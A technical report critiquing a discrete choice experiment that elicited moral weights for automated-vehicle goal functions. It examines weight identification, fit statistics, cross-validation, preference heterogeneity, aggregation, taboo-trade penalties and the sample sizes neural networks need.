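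The choice experiment used text because six attributes are hard to draw, but the format can affect the answers. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared 2D schematics with 3D animations. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) concludes from this line of work that immersive formats make people focus more on outcomes. Some respondents in the choice experiment said they would have been more confident if they could have seen the situation.

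The researchers describe the third column as the vehicle taking no action, but respondents were not told what would happen in that case. An opt-out makes sense in a survey on drug funding, where a health service can decline both drugs. But a vehicle that takes no action keeps moving and may hit someone, so for a goal function it would be better to omit the column or describe its outcome as the other columns do.

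The survey had three safeguards against careless answers: an instruction that checked whether people were reading, a task in which one option was better on every attribute, and a repeated task. The researchers excluded two people based on the first two checks, which left 87. They also report that respondents switched between options on 55.8 percent of consecutive tasks, and treat this as a sign of engagement. This is weak evidence, since someone who chose between A and B by tossing a coin would switch about half the time. Switching does show that a person wasn't always clicking on the same side, and the researchers found no one who did.

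The repeated task could also help distinguish wavering from firm disagreement. One repeat per person is not enough to do this well, so studies should include several where possible.

Of the 89 recruits, 78 percent were students and 80 percent were between 18 and 24. Only 8 percent mainly travelled by car. The researchers wanted a homogeneous group and do not claim that it represents the Netherlands or anywhere else.

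### Estimating the weights by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose that 100 people choose between a severe injury and a fatality, all else being equal, and 76 choose the injury (these numbers are invented). If the two scores differ by g, the logit formula gives each choice of the injury a probability of P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). The probability of the whole set of answers is the product of 76 factors of P and 24 factors of 1 − P. Products of so many small numbers are unwieldy, so software adds up their logarithms instead:

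LL(g) = 76 ln P + 24 ln(1 − P)

With g = 0, the model treats the options as equally good and this log-likelihood is −69.3. With g = 2, it is −60.7. It peaks at −55.1 when g is 1.15, where P is exactly 0.76. A larger gap would make the 76 choices more probable, but it would lower the log-likelihood overall because the other 24 would become much less probable.

With many attributes, the software adjusts all the weights together until no small change improves the total. Gros and colleagues used the program Biogeme, which needed three or four steps and at most 11 seconds per model in their cross-validation. The main alternative is Bayesian estimation, which Betancourt uses in *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026). It combines the choices with prior assumptions about the weights and gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. This helps when data are scarce, because the uncertainty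 carries through to any ratio calculated from the weights.

The researchers fitted one model to the 837 critical choices and another to the 1,251 non-critical ones. Each model has a weight for every level and a constant for each of the three columns. The constants capture any tendency to pick the left or right option and the general reluctance to opt out. A vehicle should ignore the constants, since its options have no left or right column.

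### Reading the weights

In the critical model, a fatality has a weight of −0.70 and a severe injury has a weight of +0.45. Every critical option contained one or the other, so only the difference of 1.15 affects the predictions, and the plus sign does not mean that respondents liked severe injuries. Since exp(1.15) is about 3.2, the model gives odds of 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 76 percent, that a respondent prefers the severe injury to the fatality when everything else is equal.

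Because only the gaps between scores matter, even unlimited data cannot rule out adding the same constant to every score. Betancourt calls this a translation redundancy. Analysts therefore have to fix a zero point. Under dummy coding, they give one level of each attribute a weight of zero and measure the other three from it. If "legal" is the baseline, the weight on running a red light is its penalty compared with driving legally. Choosing another baseline changes all the attribute's weights but not the gaps between them. Effects coding, which the Indian fever survey used, makes an attribute's weights sum to zero, so each weight measures a level's distance from the average across that attribute's levels.

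Gros and colleagues say that they set the first level of each attribute to zero, but their tables suggest otherwise. The critical table gives "Fully legal" a weight of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.41, although a weight fixed at zero has no error. In the non-critical table, no baseline is exactly zero. The reported total of 23 parameters for the critical model also adds up only if the software estimated every level and all three constants. The choices can determine at most 16 parameters (14 gaps between levels and two between constants). If so, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the published set is one of them. The gaps between levels are the same in every set, so they are much more meaningful than the individual weights and their significance tests.

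It is safer, then, to turn the published weights into gaps before reading them:

| Change, all else equal | Critical model | Non-critical model |
|---|---|---|
| No physical harm to minor injury | not asked | −1.12 |
| Severe injury to fatality | −1.15 | not asked |
| Moderate distress to severe trauma | −0.55 | −1.46 |
| Harmed person fully responsible to not responsible | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Harmed person 80 or older to child | −1.30 | −0.32 |
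| Legal to briefly entering a bus lane | −1.71 | −0.60 |
| Legal to running a red light | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| Minimal to high environmental harm | −0.60 | −0.66 |

(Within some attributes the penalties do not rise steadily with severity, which is a problem in its own right.)

We can apply the non-critical weights to the published example. The shared injury and distress cancel out. Option 1 gains 0.15 for harming the person of 80 or over rather than the younger adult, and another 0.41 for the milder infraction. Option 2 gains 0.19 on responsibility and 0.66 on environmental harm, so it wins by 0.29. The model predicts that about 57 percent of people would choose option 2, but the vehicle would choose it every time. Anyone who objects can see that the result depended on the environmental weight.

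The critical column has a worse fault. The penalty for briefly entering a bus lane is 1.71, while the penalty for a death is only 1.15 greater than for a severe injury. A vehicle that maximised this function would stay in its lane and kill someone rather than cross into the bus lane and injure them severely. The respondents probably did not want this, since all of them said that the vehicle should always take physical harm into account, and 21 percent said that it should never consider legality. The legality weights may be badly estimated because there were so few critical tasks, but the vehicle would act on them anyway. An engineer can catch this kind of fault in a readable function by comparing two numbers.

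#### Why weights from different models are hard to compare

The overall size of the weights reflects both how much people care and how consistently they choose, and the data cannot separate the two. Betancourt calls this a scale redundancy. If two groups make the same moral trade-offs but the second is tired and answers less consistently, all of its weights will be smaller, as if its members cared less about everything.

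In Gros and colleagues' critical model, harming someone with no responsibility has a weight of about −1.9, compared with −0.72 in their non-critical model. They conclude that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. The raw weights aren't enough to show this, because the non-critical choices may have been noisier. Dividing one gap between weights by another from the same model removes the effect of noise. Responsibility counts for about as much as running a red light in the critical model (1.89 / 1.87), and about half as much as running a red light in the non-critical model (0.49 / 1.01). So their conclusion holds, at least when responsibility is measured relative to legality.

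#### Putting a margin of error on a gap

The margin of error of a gap depends on how the errors in the two weights are related. If the weights have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and their estimates have a correlation of r, the standard error of the gap is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂)

The published values give a standard error of about 0.16 for the gap between severe injury and fatality. The gap of 1.15 has a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.85 to 1.46, or odds between 2.3 and 4.3 to 1. The result is solid, though the true interval is probably somewhat wider because the formula treats 24 answers from one person as if they came from 24 people.

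The result for psychological harm in critical scenarios is much less solid. Gros and colleagues report that moderate distress and severe trauma are each highly significant. But the gap between the two estimates is only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.37 because their correlation is −0.95. The data are therefore compatible with no difference between distress and lasting trauma. Since every critical option had one or the other, the choice between A and B could reveal only that difference about psychological harm.

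The researchers interpret some of these correlations as facts about moral psychology. For example, because the estimates for physical and psychological harm are correlated, they suggest that people treat the two as jointly adding to the severity of an outcome. This is a mistake because the model gives everybody the same weights, so a correlation between two estimates can only describe how their errors move together. That depends largely on which levels appeared together in the tasks, so the correlation is a reason to improve the experiment's design.

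### How far the respondents agreed

Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It suits this survey because it can handle people who answered different subsets of the tasks. They found an alpha of 0.29. If A and B were equally popular overall, two random respondents facing the same task gave different answers about 38 percent of the time (calculated from the published figures, not reported in the paper).

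An alpha of 0.29 is low by the usual standards, which call for at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. But those standards come from tasks such as classifying documents, where raters are supposed to find the same answer. Gros and colleagues argue that their respondents simply hold different values. However, wavering can also lower alpha, and some respondents admitted that they might answer the same scenario differently next time. Gros and colleagues still deserve credit for reporting alpha, which they believe no earlier study of this kind has done.

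### Two traps in judging the fit

The first trap is rho-squared, the standard measure of fit for choice models. It compares the model's log-likelihood with that of a simpler benchmark:

ρ² = 1 − LL(model) / LL(benchmark)

A value of 0 means the model is no better than the benchmark, and 1 means it predicts every choice with certainty. Gros and colleagues report 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical one, and call the fit strong. *Understanding Mode Choice Behavior of People with Disabilities* (2025) attributes to McFadden the common rule of thumb that a value from 0.2 to 0.4 is already very good.

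The result depends on the benchmark, however. Mokhtarian (2016), in *Discrete choice models' ρ2*, distinguishes two common ones: a model that assigns every option the same probability, and a model that assigns each option its overall share of people's choices. The reported log-likelihood for the critical model is −523.92. With three equally likely options, 837 choices have a log-likelihood of 837 × ln(1/3), or −919.5, and 1 − 523.92 / 919.5 is 0.43. So Gros and colleagues used the first benchmark, which predicts that a third of all answers will be "no choice", although the actual share was 3.4 percent.

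This report's own recalculation assumes that respondents opted out 3.4 percent of the time in both critical and non-critical tasks and otherwise split evenly between A and B. A benchmark model based only on these shares has a log-likelihood of −0.819 per choice, or −685.7 for the critical data. Against this benchmark, rho-squared falls from 0.43 to 0.24 for the critical data and from 0.46 to 0.28 for the non-critical data. Both values would be slightly lower if A and B were not equally popular. Against the original benchmark, a model with no moral attributes would score 0.25 just by predicting that people rarely opt out, and that would already count as a very good fit.

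This happens in transport research too. In TFResource's *Chapter 5 Data Assembly and Estimation of Simple Multinomial Logit Models*, a model of how people in San Francisco get to work scores 0.50 against equal shares and 0.12 against the observed shares. TFResource advises against using equal shares as the benchmark when the observed shares are very unequal, and adds that there are no real guidelines for what counts as a good value. The moral attributes in the vehicle study clearly explain something, but much less than 0.43 suggests.

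*Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (2018) points out that checking whether a model reproduces the overall shares is of little use when the model matches them by construction, as a logit with a full set of constants does. Comparing predicted and observed shares within each of the 30 tasks would be more informative.

The published weights and the published accuracy belong to different models, and overlooking this is the second trap. Gros and colleagues measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the choices into five parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the other four. These models picked the right option 63.8 percent of the time on average, with individual folds between 57.5 and 66.6 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, because the researchers excluded opt-outs from this test.

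But they had simplified both models before the test. In the critical model, 13 pairs of estimates had correlations above 0.8 or below −0.8, as did 30 pairs in the non-critical model, so they dropped or merged levels until each model had about 14 parameters. The published weights and rho-squared values come from the full models, which have 23 and 25 parameters. The paper's other fit statistics confirm this. For example, the critical model's reported Akaike information criterion (twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood) is 1,093.85, which matches 23 parameters.

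The 63.8 percent therefore does not measure how well the published weights predict. The simplification can also change the ethics. The moderate infraction is one of the critical levels listed as dropped or merged. If the researchers dropped it, the simplified model treats speeding through a residential area as fully legal while still penalising use of the bus lane. Anyone who wants to install the function has to choose one version and publish its weights and accuracy.

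Elsewhere the researchers report accuracies of about 70 percent for early, middle and late tasks, to show that respondents did not tire. Those accuracies are higher than the accuracy in any of the five folds, so they probably come from the full models or from testing the models on choices used to fit them.

The researchers must have split the data by choice rather than by person, because each fold contains 417 or 418 choices. Every person answered 24 tasks, so folds made up of whole people would have sizes divisible by 24. For each answer the model predicted, the training data therefore included other answers from the same person and other people's answers to the same task. A vehicle will face combinations of attributes that no respondent was shown. Holding back whole tasks would test how well the model predicts choices between new combinations, but with only 12 critical tasks, each one held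 back would leave the weights even less well determined.

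## Making a readable model fit how people judge

The multinomial logit gives everyone the same weights. A large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on any other, and the penalty for a red light is the same whoever is in danger. Many people's moral judgments don't work like this. Choice modellers can let the weights vary between people, add a penalty for trades that people refuse to make, or replace a weight with a short rule. Each change keeps the model's numbers visible but adds more of them.

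### When people hold different values

Gros and colleagues' respondents agreed only weakly with one another (an alpha of 0.29), yet the fitted model treats them as one person. A mixed logit instead assumes that each person has their own set of weights, β, drawn from a distribution f(β) whose centre and spread the analyst estimates. If P_t(β) is the logit probability of the answer that a person gave in task t, the probability of all of that person's answers is

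P(answers) = ∫ [∏_t P_t(β)] f(β) dβ

The product uses the same β for all of a person's tasks, which helps the model distinguish steady differences between people from inconsistency in one person's choices. The estimated spread of weights widens when some people consistently put safety before money and others consistently do the reverse, but not when people contradict themselves. The integral has no closed-form solution, so software draws many sets of weights at random, calculates the product for each and averages the results.

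Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose national transport schemes. Each scheme raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by five a year. Everyone judged all 16 possible schemes. A plain logit had a log-likelihood of −721.2. Letting the constant and all four weights vary between people raised it to −585.6, a large improvement for five extra parameters.

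The researchers modelled the weights with lognormal distributions, which prevent a weight from changing sign. They estimated that someone one standard deviation above the middle of the population has a tax weight about seven times that of someone one standard deviation below. For deaths the factor is less than three, so the commuters differed more in how they weighed taxes than in how they weighed deaths.

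A machine still needs one set of weights, and the choice matters because people's weights vary. The median weights are nearly equal, at 1.52 for the five deaths and 1.46 for the €300. But the long upper tail of a lognormal distribution pulls up the average, to 1.74 for the deaths and 2.41 for the tax (calculated from the published estimates). All else being equal, a machine that used the averages would accept five more deaths a year in exchange for the tax cut, because of a minority with very large tax weights.

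Much of the improvement in fit comes from linking each person's 16 answers, so it may not help a vehicle much in predicting the judgment of someone who hasn't taken the survey. The main benefit for a goal function is that the model shows where people disagree.

#### Latent classes

A latent class model replaces the continuous spread with a few groups. In Choice Modelling Academy's *Latent class models* (2025), each person belongs to one of C classes, each class c has its own weights β_c, and the analyst cannot observe who belongs to which. Software estimates all the weights together with π_c, the probability of belonging to class c:

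P(answers) = Σ_c π_c ∏_t P_t(β_c)

Analysts choose the number of classes by fitting the model with different numbers and comparing the results on a measure that penalises extra parameters. This is usually the Bayesian information criterion, k ln(n) − 2LL, where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and LL is the log-likelihood. Lower values are better. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which studied the ethical principles people want AI systems to follow, chose four classes because the models with three and five had higher values. A fitted model also gives the probability that each respondent belongs to each class, given their answers.

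Classes can reveal a minority that an average hides. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits a related model to human choices from the Moral Machine survey. The model scores each of 50 characters instead of weighting attributes. The largest component, with 59 percent of the comparisons, favored children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 percent, favored doctors, executives and other law-abiding, high-status people over children and pregnant women. A third component accounted for the remaining 15 percent.

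These are shares of comparisons, however, because the model assigns a component to each comparison separately. The 26 percent might come from a quarter of the population or from most people on a quarter of occasions. A latent class model of the kind defined above is better suited to a goal function because it keeps each person in one class, which distinguishes these two cases.

### What one function does with hidden disagreement

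An analyst who ignores the differences and fits one function to everybody is still combining people's views. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the result follows an old voting rule. They were studying how developers train chatbots on human feedback, but the mathematics is that of the logit. Suppose that the model can give each outcome any score, every pair of outcomes is equally common in the survey, and there is unlimited data. Then the fitted scores rank the outcomes by their Borda count,

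BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b p(a, b)

where N is the number of outcomes and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The Borda count is thus an outcome's average success against all the outcomes in the survey.

Maximum likelihood fitting makes each outcome's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal its observed win rate. Since an outcome's predicted win rate rises with its score, ranking outcomes by score is the same as ranking them by how often they won.

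Suppose that a vehicle can distress a pedestrian, run a red light, or run a red light and also spill fuel. Sixty percent of people think the distress is the least bad and the spill the worst. The other 40 percent prefer the red light, then the red light with the spill, then the distress. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Outcome | Preferred to distress | Preferred to red light | Preferred to red light and spill | Average |
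|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Red light | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Red light and spill | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

(The averages leave out each outcome's comparison with itself, which does not affect the order.)

The red light gets the highest score, although most people prefer the distress. If the spill has a score of 0, the fitted scores are about 1.25 for the distress and 1.55 for the red light. The model predicts that 57 percent will choose the red light over the distress, but only 40 percent do. If the analyst removes the spill from the survey, the distress gets the highest score. Nobody would want the vehicle to spill the fuel, yet including that option in the survey changes what the vehicle does in a case that doesn't involve fuel.

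So whoever selects the tasks for a choice experiment also influences how it combines people's values. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to most choice experiments, because an efficient design shows only some pairs and a weighted sum can't give each outcome an arbitrary score. But a weighted sum with attributes for distress, red lights and spills would reproduce this example exactly.

The Borda count also rewards lying. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer the red light with the spill to the red light alone, the averages would be 60 percent for the distress, 50 for the red light with the spill and 40 for the red light alone, so the distress would rank first, as they wanted. This matters little in a campus survey, but it would matter if car makers or pressure groups could organise the respondents.

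#### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned that a choice doesn't record how much someone cares. They imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while a poorer minority badly needs the information. Mentioning the grant has a higher average benefit than leaving it out, but a function trained on choices scores it lower. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

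The two rankings agree if people's differences act like random noise that is equally large for every outcome. Moral disagreement probably doesn't meet this condition, since people differ more about some outcomes than others. When the rankings disagree, the Borda count isn't always worse. The researchers point out that giving extra influence to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

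They address this by estimating a spread as well as an average for each option's score. They tested the method on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation explained by the information available to the model was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so a low value can indicate that something is missing. The spreads in a mixed logit, which is a readable model, provide a similar signal.

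### Choosing for a divided population

A developer who has estimated latent classes can treat their shares as the machine's uncertainty about which moral view is right. One natural rule is to maximise the expected score, Σ_c π_c V_c. Invented numbers show when this differs from fitting a single function:

| | Share | Red light | Lasting trauma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 60% | −3 | −1 |
| Class 2 | 40% | −1 | −5 |
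| Expected score | | −2.2 | −2.6 |

Class 1 has an 88 percent probability of choosing the trauma over the red light, and class 2 has a 2 percent probability. Together, about 54 percent of answers favour the trauma, so a single logit fitted to this choice would have the vehicle cause the trauma. The machine that maximises the expected score runs the red light instead, because class 2's preference is twice as strong. The two machines can differ only when the classes lean opposite ways and the smaller one appears to care more.

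A class's weights are larger when its members care more, but also when they answer more consistently. Class 2 might therefore contain more careful respondents, in which case the rule gives them extra influence for being careful. Rescaling each class's weights to the same overall size would remove this advantage, but it would also erase any real difference in how much people care. The choice data can't be used to determine which approach is fairer, so the developer has to decide and disclose the decision. The same problem affects the average weights from a mixed logit.

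Averaging can also leave a minority with outcomes it finds intolerable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) compared ways of deciding which options a society should accept at all. In one test, they used the weights that 301 people gave to eight features of kidney patients, and applied each rule to 60 sets of 100 random recipients. One rule accepted an option if its average utility exceeded the average person's threshold for approval. In 27 of the 60 sets, this rule accepted at least one option that a dissenting group should have been able to veto, given the group's size. Simple majority approval did so in 37 sets.

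The rule they favour never failed this test. Under it, a group of people who all disapprove of an option can block it if the ratio of their number to the number who approve is greater than the share of options that they do not unanimously prefer to it. For example, if 80 people approve and 20 do not, the 20 can block the option if they unanimously prefer more than three quarters of the options to it. The rule produces a list of acceptable options, so a vehicle would still need a goal function to pick one, and a plan for when the list is empty.

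### When people refuse to trade

In a weighted sum, enough saved minutes will always pay for a death. Psychologists call a trade "taboo" when it gives up something sacred, such as a life, for something secular, such as money. Chorus and colleagues add a penalty for such trades to the usual score:

V = Σ_m β_m x_m + Σ_(m,n) τ_(m→n) I_(m→n)

Here x_m is the change in attribute m from the status quo. The indicator I_(m→n) is 1 if the option makes the sacred attribute m worse and the secular attribute n better, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ is normally negative and applies only in that direction, since people do not object to spending money to save lives.

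In the transport survey, deaths and injuries were the sacred attributes and tax and travel time the secular ones, which gives four possible taboo trades. The researchers could recover a separate penalty for each trade from 9,600 simulated choices, but from the 1,584 real choices they could estimate only one generic penalty for any scheme that involves at least one taboo trade. That penalty was −0.44, compared with −0.57 for an extra 20 minutes of travel per working day.

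The evidence from this experiment is fairly weak. The penalty is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-tailed test, which the researchers justify on the grounds that they had predicted its sign. Adding the penalty to the model reduced the average error in predicted support for schemes with taboo trades from 3.65 to 2.68 percentage points. But the model still underestimated support for the scheme that cut tax and travel time but increased both injuries and deaths. It predicted 24 percent support with the penalty and 21 percent without it, while actual support was 29 percent.

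Allowing for differences between people makes the penalty clearer. In a model where only the constant and the penalty vary, the penalty averages −0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.53. Taken literally, about a third of commuters enjoy taboo trades, but this is probably a side effect of assuming a normal distribution. Letting all the weights vary raises the log-likelihood by 135.6, and adding the penalty then raises it by another 6.6. An analyst who can add only a few parameters should therefore model the differences between people before adding the penalty.

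A later study, *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the penalty can still greatly affect the trade-off ratios. It found aversion to taboo trade-offs in two choice experiments on public health policy. In one, the estimated willingness to pay to save another patient's life was about 3.5 times higher when the model had no penalty. A plain weighted sum can explain a refusal to trade only by inflating the weight on life. The study also found classes of respondents who treated the trades as taboo and others who did not.

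Whether a machine should have the penalty is a separate question. Chorus and colleagues present their model as a description of behaviour, and doubt that the discomfort of making a taboo choice should count when a government makes the choice instead. People also avoid that discomfort when a vehicle chooses for them. But some people refuse these trades because they think the trades are wrong whoever makes them, and the two motives can't be told apart from the survey answers. The refusals may not be very stable, either. Chorus and colleagues cite a survey by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that asked about saving $100 million by cleaning up less of a waste site, which would lead to 200 deaths. Support ranged from 35 to 72 percent depending on the wording.

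A developer who does want the penalty has two technical problems to solve. First, the penalty requires a status quo, so the developer must choose one, such as the outcome of braking in lane. Second, the penalty is finite and fixed, so a large enough benefit can still outweigh a death, and a thousand deaths incur the same penalty as one (though the ordinary weight on deaths still applies). If people mean that a vehicle must never make a certain trade, a hard constraint expresses this better.

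### When people use rules of thumb

Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney patients show how people depart from a weighted sum when they judge individual cases. Twenty members of the American public each compared three pairs of patients while explaining their reasoning. Ten used thresholds or other nonlinear transformations. Three of those ten treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, and one of the three explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Some participants counted dependents only if the patient was young. Others ignored small differences, or set most features aside and decided by a single one.

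Four participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining it, and no fixed formula can represent such changes. Still, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weighted features was closest to their own, though they could not give exact weights. A weighted sum may be a reasonable first approximation even for people who don't follow it strictly.

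Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, turn these observations into a model with two stages. An editing rule h_i first converts each feature into a score, and a fixed rule then combines the scores:

P(1 over 2) = σ( Σ_i [h_i(x_1i) − h_i(x_2i)] )

where x_1i is the value of feature i for patient 1, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logit's. If h_i simply multiplies the feature by a weight, this is the ordinary logit. If h_i gives 0 for no dependents and 1 for any other number, it is the yes-or-no rule. An editing rule can also depend on one other feature, so that dependents count only for young patients.

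They derive this form from five axioms:

- Swapping the order of two options doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- The probability of preferring A to C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C.
- For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that produces exactly that probability. (This is a technical condition.)
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
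- A weaker alternative to the fourth axiom exempts a few chosen features, which may alter how the others count.

The first three imply that each option has a single score and that only the difference between scores matters. The fourth splits the score into one term per feature, while the fifth lets those terms depend on the chosen features.

These axioms rule out some of the habits from the interviews. Ignoring small differences requires comparing the two patients, but an editing rule is applied to one patient at a time. Counting how many features favour each patient also requires a comparison, because a lead of one dependent counts as much as a lead of two. The researchers' simulations support this, since the two-stage model beat the baselines for all five simulated decision-makers except the one who counted features in this way.

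The researchers also tested the model on real choices between kidney patients. They fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in another, with more than 300 answers per person, and tested it on the 30 percent of answers they had held back. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |
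| Logistic model (weighted sum) | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87 | 84 | 88 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Neural network that scores each patient separately | 90 | 78 | 77 |

For real people, the two-stage model is at most one percentage point more accurate than a plain weighted sum. Its advantage is clear only for simulated people, whom the researchers programmed to use thresholds and similar rules. The case for it therefore depends on whether it better describes how people reason, which high accuracy can't show. In the model fitted to one participant, any number of dependents counted about the same, and extra years of life mattered only for patients with none. Someone could ask that participant whether this is right. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they still need studies with users.

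An ordinary logit can already do much of what the two-stage model does. Gros and colleagues give every level of an attribute its own weight, which allows thresholds and diminishing effects. The logistic model in the table had to use one weight per feature, so part of its disadvantage with the simulated people comes from how the researchers coded the features. Beyond this, the two-stage model lets the effect of one feature depend on another and requires each editing rule to only rise or only fall. The first addition would let a vehicle study represent its respondents' view that responsibility counts for less when the person at risk is a child. But 24 answers per person would be far too few to learn individual rules, so the analyst would have to estimate them for the whole sample or for a few classes of respondents.

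### How much a reader can take

The critical model in the vehicle study has 14 gaps between levels. Each remedy increases the count:

| Model | Numbers to read |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum | 14 |
| One weighted sum with a generic taboo penalty | 15 |
| Mixed logit | 28 (an average and a spread for each gap), or 119 with all correlations |
| One weighted sum whose other weights depend on the victim's age | 47 |
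| Four latent classes | 59, including three shares |
| Four latent classes with a penalty and dependence on age | 195 |

An engineer can check a model with latent classes by verifying 14 numbers, as before, even though the model has more weights in total. This works if the machine maximises the expected score and each class has a plain weighted sum, because the expected score is then also a weighted sum, whose weights are the averages of the classes' weights. The public can use the separate lists to see which groups lose from a particular trade-off. If the classes instead vote on each decision, checking the 14 averages is no longer enough, because the machine's behaviour doesn't follow from one list.

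Penalties and conditional rules make a model harder to verify. With a generic penalty, one comparison between a red light and a trauma no longer covers every situation, so the engineer has to check each trade-off with and without the penalty, which is manageable. If the weights depend on age, there is a separate list for each of four age groups, which is tedious but possible to read. If they depended on two such attributes, there would be 16 lists, and a pedestrian with a complaint would struggle to find the right one.

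A reasonable limit is therefore one penalty, one attribute on which the others depend, and about four classes, preferably not all in the same model. The available data usually cannot support much more. Chorus and colleagues could estimate only one of four penalties, Cousins and colleagues allowed only one conditioning feature per person, and Chawla and colleagues could reliably recover up to four components from simulated data but not five. Larger models need far more data. *AllotNet* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model of aid allocation with 120 numbers in its readable core, relies on 100 million synthetic observations to justify its size. The vehicle study had too few critical tasks even for its 14 gaps, so it would need a larger design to add the generic penalty. That penalty might help stop the vehicle from letting someone die to keep out of a bus lane.

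## Training a neural network on the same choices and measuring the accuracy gap

A neural network trained on enough choices can learn patterns, such as a taboo penalty or a conditional weight, that an analyst would have to think of before adding them to a choice model. Fitting both models to the same choices shows how much accuracy is lost by using the readable one. Premise 6 of the argument for transparency depends on this loss not being too large.

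### How a network learns from pairs of outcomes

The network can take the same inputs as a choice model, a list of ones and zeros recording which level of each attribute an outcome has. It computes many weighted sums of these inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each sum and its function together form a hidden unit. The results feed into another layer of hidden units or are combined into a single score. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole network would be equivalent to one weighted sum of the inputs.

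To learn from a choice between A and B, the network scores both outcomes and the logit formula turns the two scores into P, the probability of choosing A. If y is 1 when the respondent chose A and 0 when they chose B, the cross-entropy loss for that answer is

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

Suppose the network gives a 76 percent probability that a respondent prefers a severe injury to a fatality. The loss is 0.27 if the respondent chooses the injury and 1.43 if they choose the fatality. If 76 out of 100 people choose the injury, the total loss is 55.1, which is the log-likelihood from the earlier logit example with its sign reversed. So training a network to minimize this loss is maximum likelihood estimation.

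The search for the best weights is different, though. A logit's log-likelihood has no false peaks, so software climbs it in a few steps. A network's loss has many valleys. The software starts from random weights and, after each batch of answers, nudges all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Two runs can end with very different weights and nearly the same predictions. (Developers of language models train reward models in the same way, on pairs of responses that people have compared.)

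Some networks take in both outcomes at once and output P directly, which gives them more freedom, but they no longer assign a score to each outcome. For a vehicle with three possible manoeuvres, braking might then beat swerving, swerving beat carrying on, and carrying on beat braking. A goal function has to score outcomes separately, and this restriction can reduce accuracy. In one of Cousins and colleagues' kidney studies, a network that scored outcomes separately was 8 percentage points less accurate than one that did not. Both of the Moral Machine networks described below take in the two outcomes together, so their accuracy is that of predictors a vehicle could not maximise.

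### What happens to the trade-offs

In a choice model, the penalty for running a red light is a single number that an engineer can look up. In a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, the red light affects the output along 32 × 32 × 32, or 32,768, paths, and the other attributes determine which are active. The network therefore has no general penalty to put a margin of error on, and no trade-off ratio that holds in every case.

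Mistakes are also harder to fix in a neural network. If the penalty for entering a bus lane is too high in a weighted sum, an engineer can lower it and know exactly which comparisons will change. In a network, any change to the weights can affect outcomes that have nothing to do with bus lanes, so the engineer has to test everything again.

### How many choices a network needs

A common rule in machine learning is to have ten observations per weight in the network. Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2018), in *Is your dataset big enough?*, tested this rule on choice data. They simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices among three options, using nine versions of the true decision process (a plain logit, a mixed logit and a regret model, each with three levels of noise). They trained networks on more and more of the data until extra choices stopped improving the predictions, which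 took between 22 and 54 choices per weight. Three real datasets required between 27 and 31.

They recommend at least 50 to be safe. Fewer may be enough if the analyst only wants to predict the right option and not its probability, but even then they consider ten too optimistic. Surprisingly, the networks needed more data when the choices were less noisy, probably because there was more to learn from them. The rule comes from networks with a single hidden layer, so it is only a rough guide for deeper ones.

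By this rule, Gros and colleagues' 2,088 choices would support a network with about 42 weights. The 837 critical choices alone would support 16, just enough for one hidden unit, with 14 weights for the gaps between levels, a constant and an output weight. But a network with one hidden unit only applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, so it can't learn how attributes interact. A network with 3,000 weights would need 150,000 choices, or 6,250 people answering 24 tasks each.

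Choice modellers have a similar rule of 30 observations per parameter, which is much easier to satisfy because their models have few parameters. Neither rule accounts for how many different tasks people answered. A network trained on 12 critical tasks could learn the split between A and B in each of them and still be unable to predict what people would choose in a thirteenth, even if a million people had taken part.

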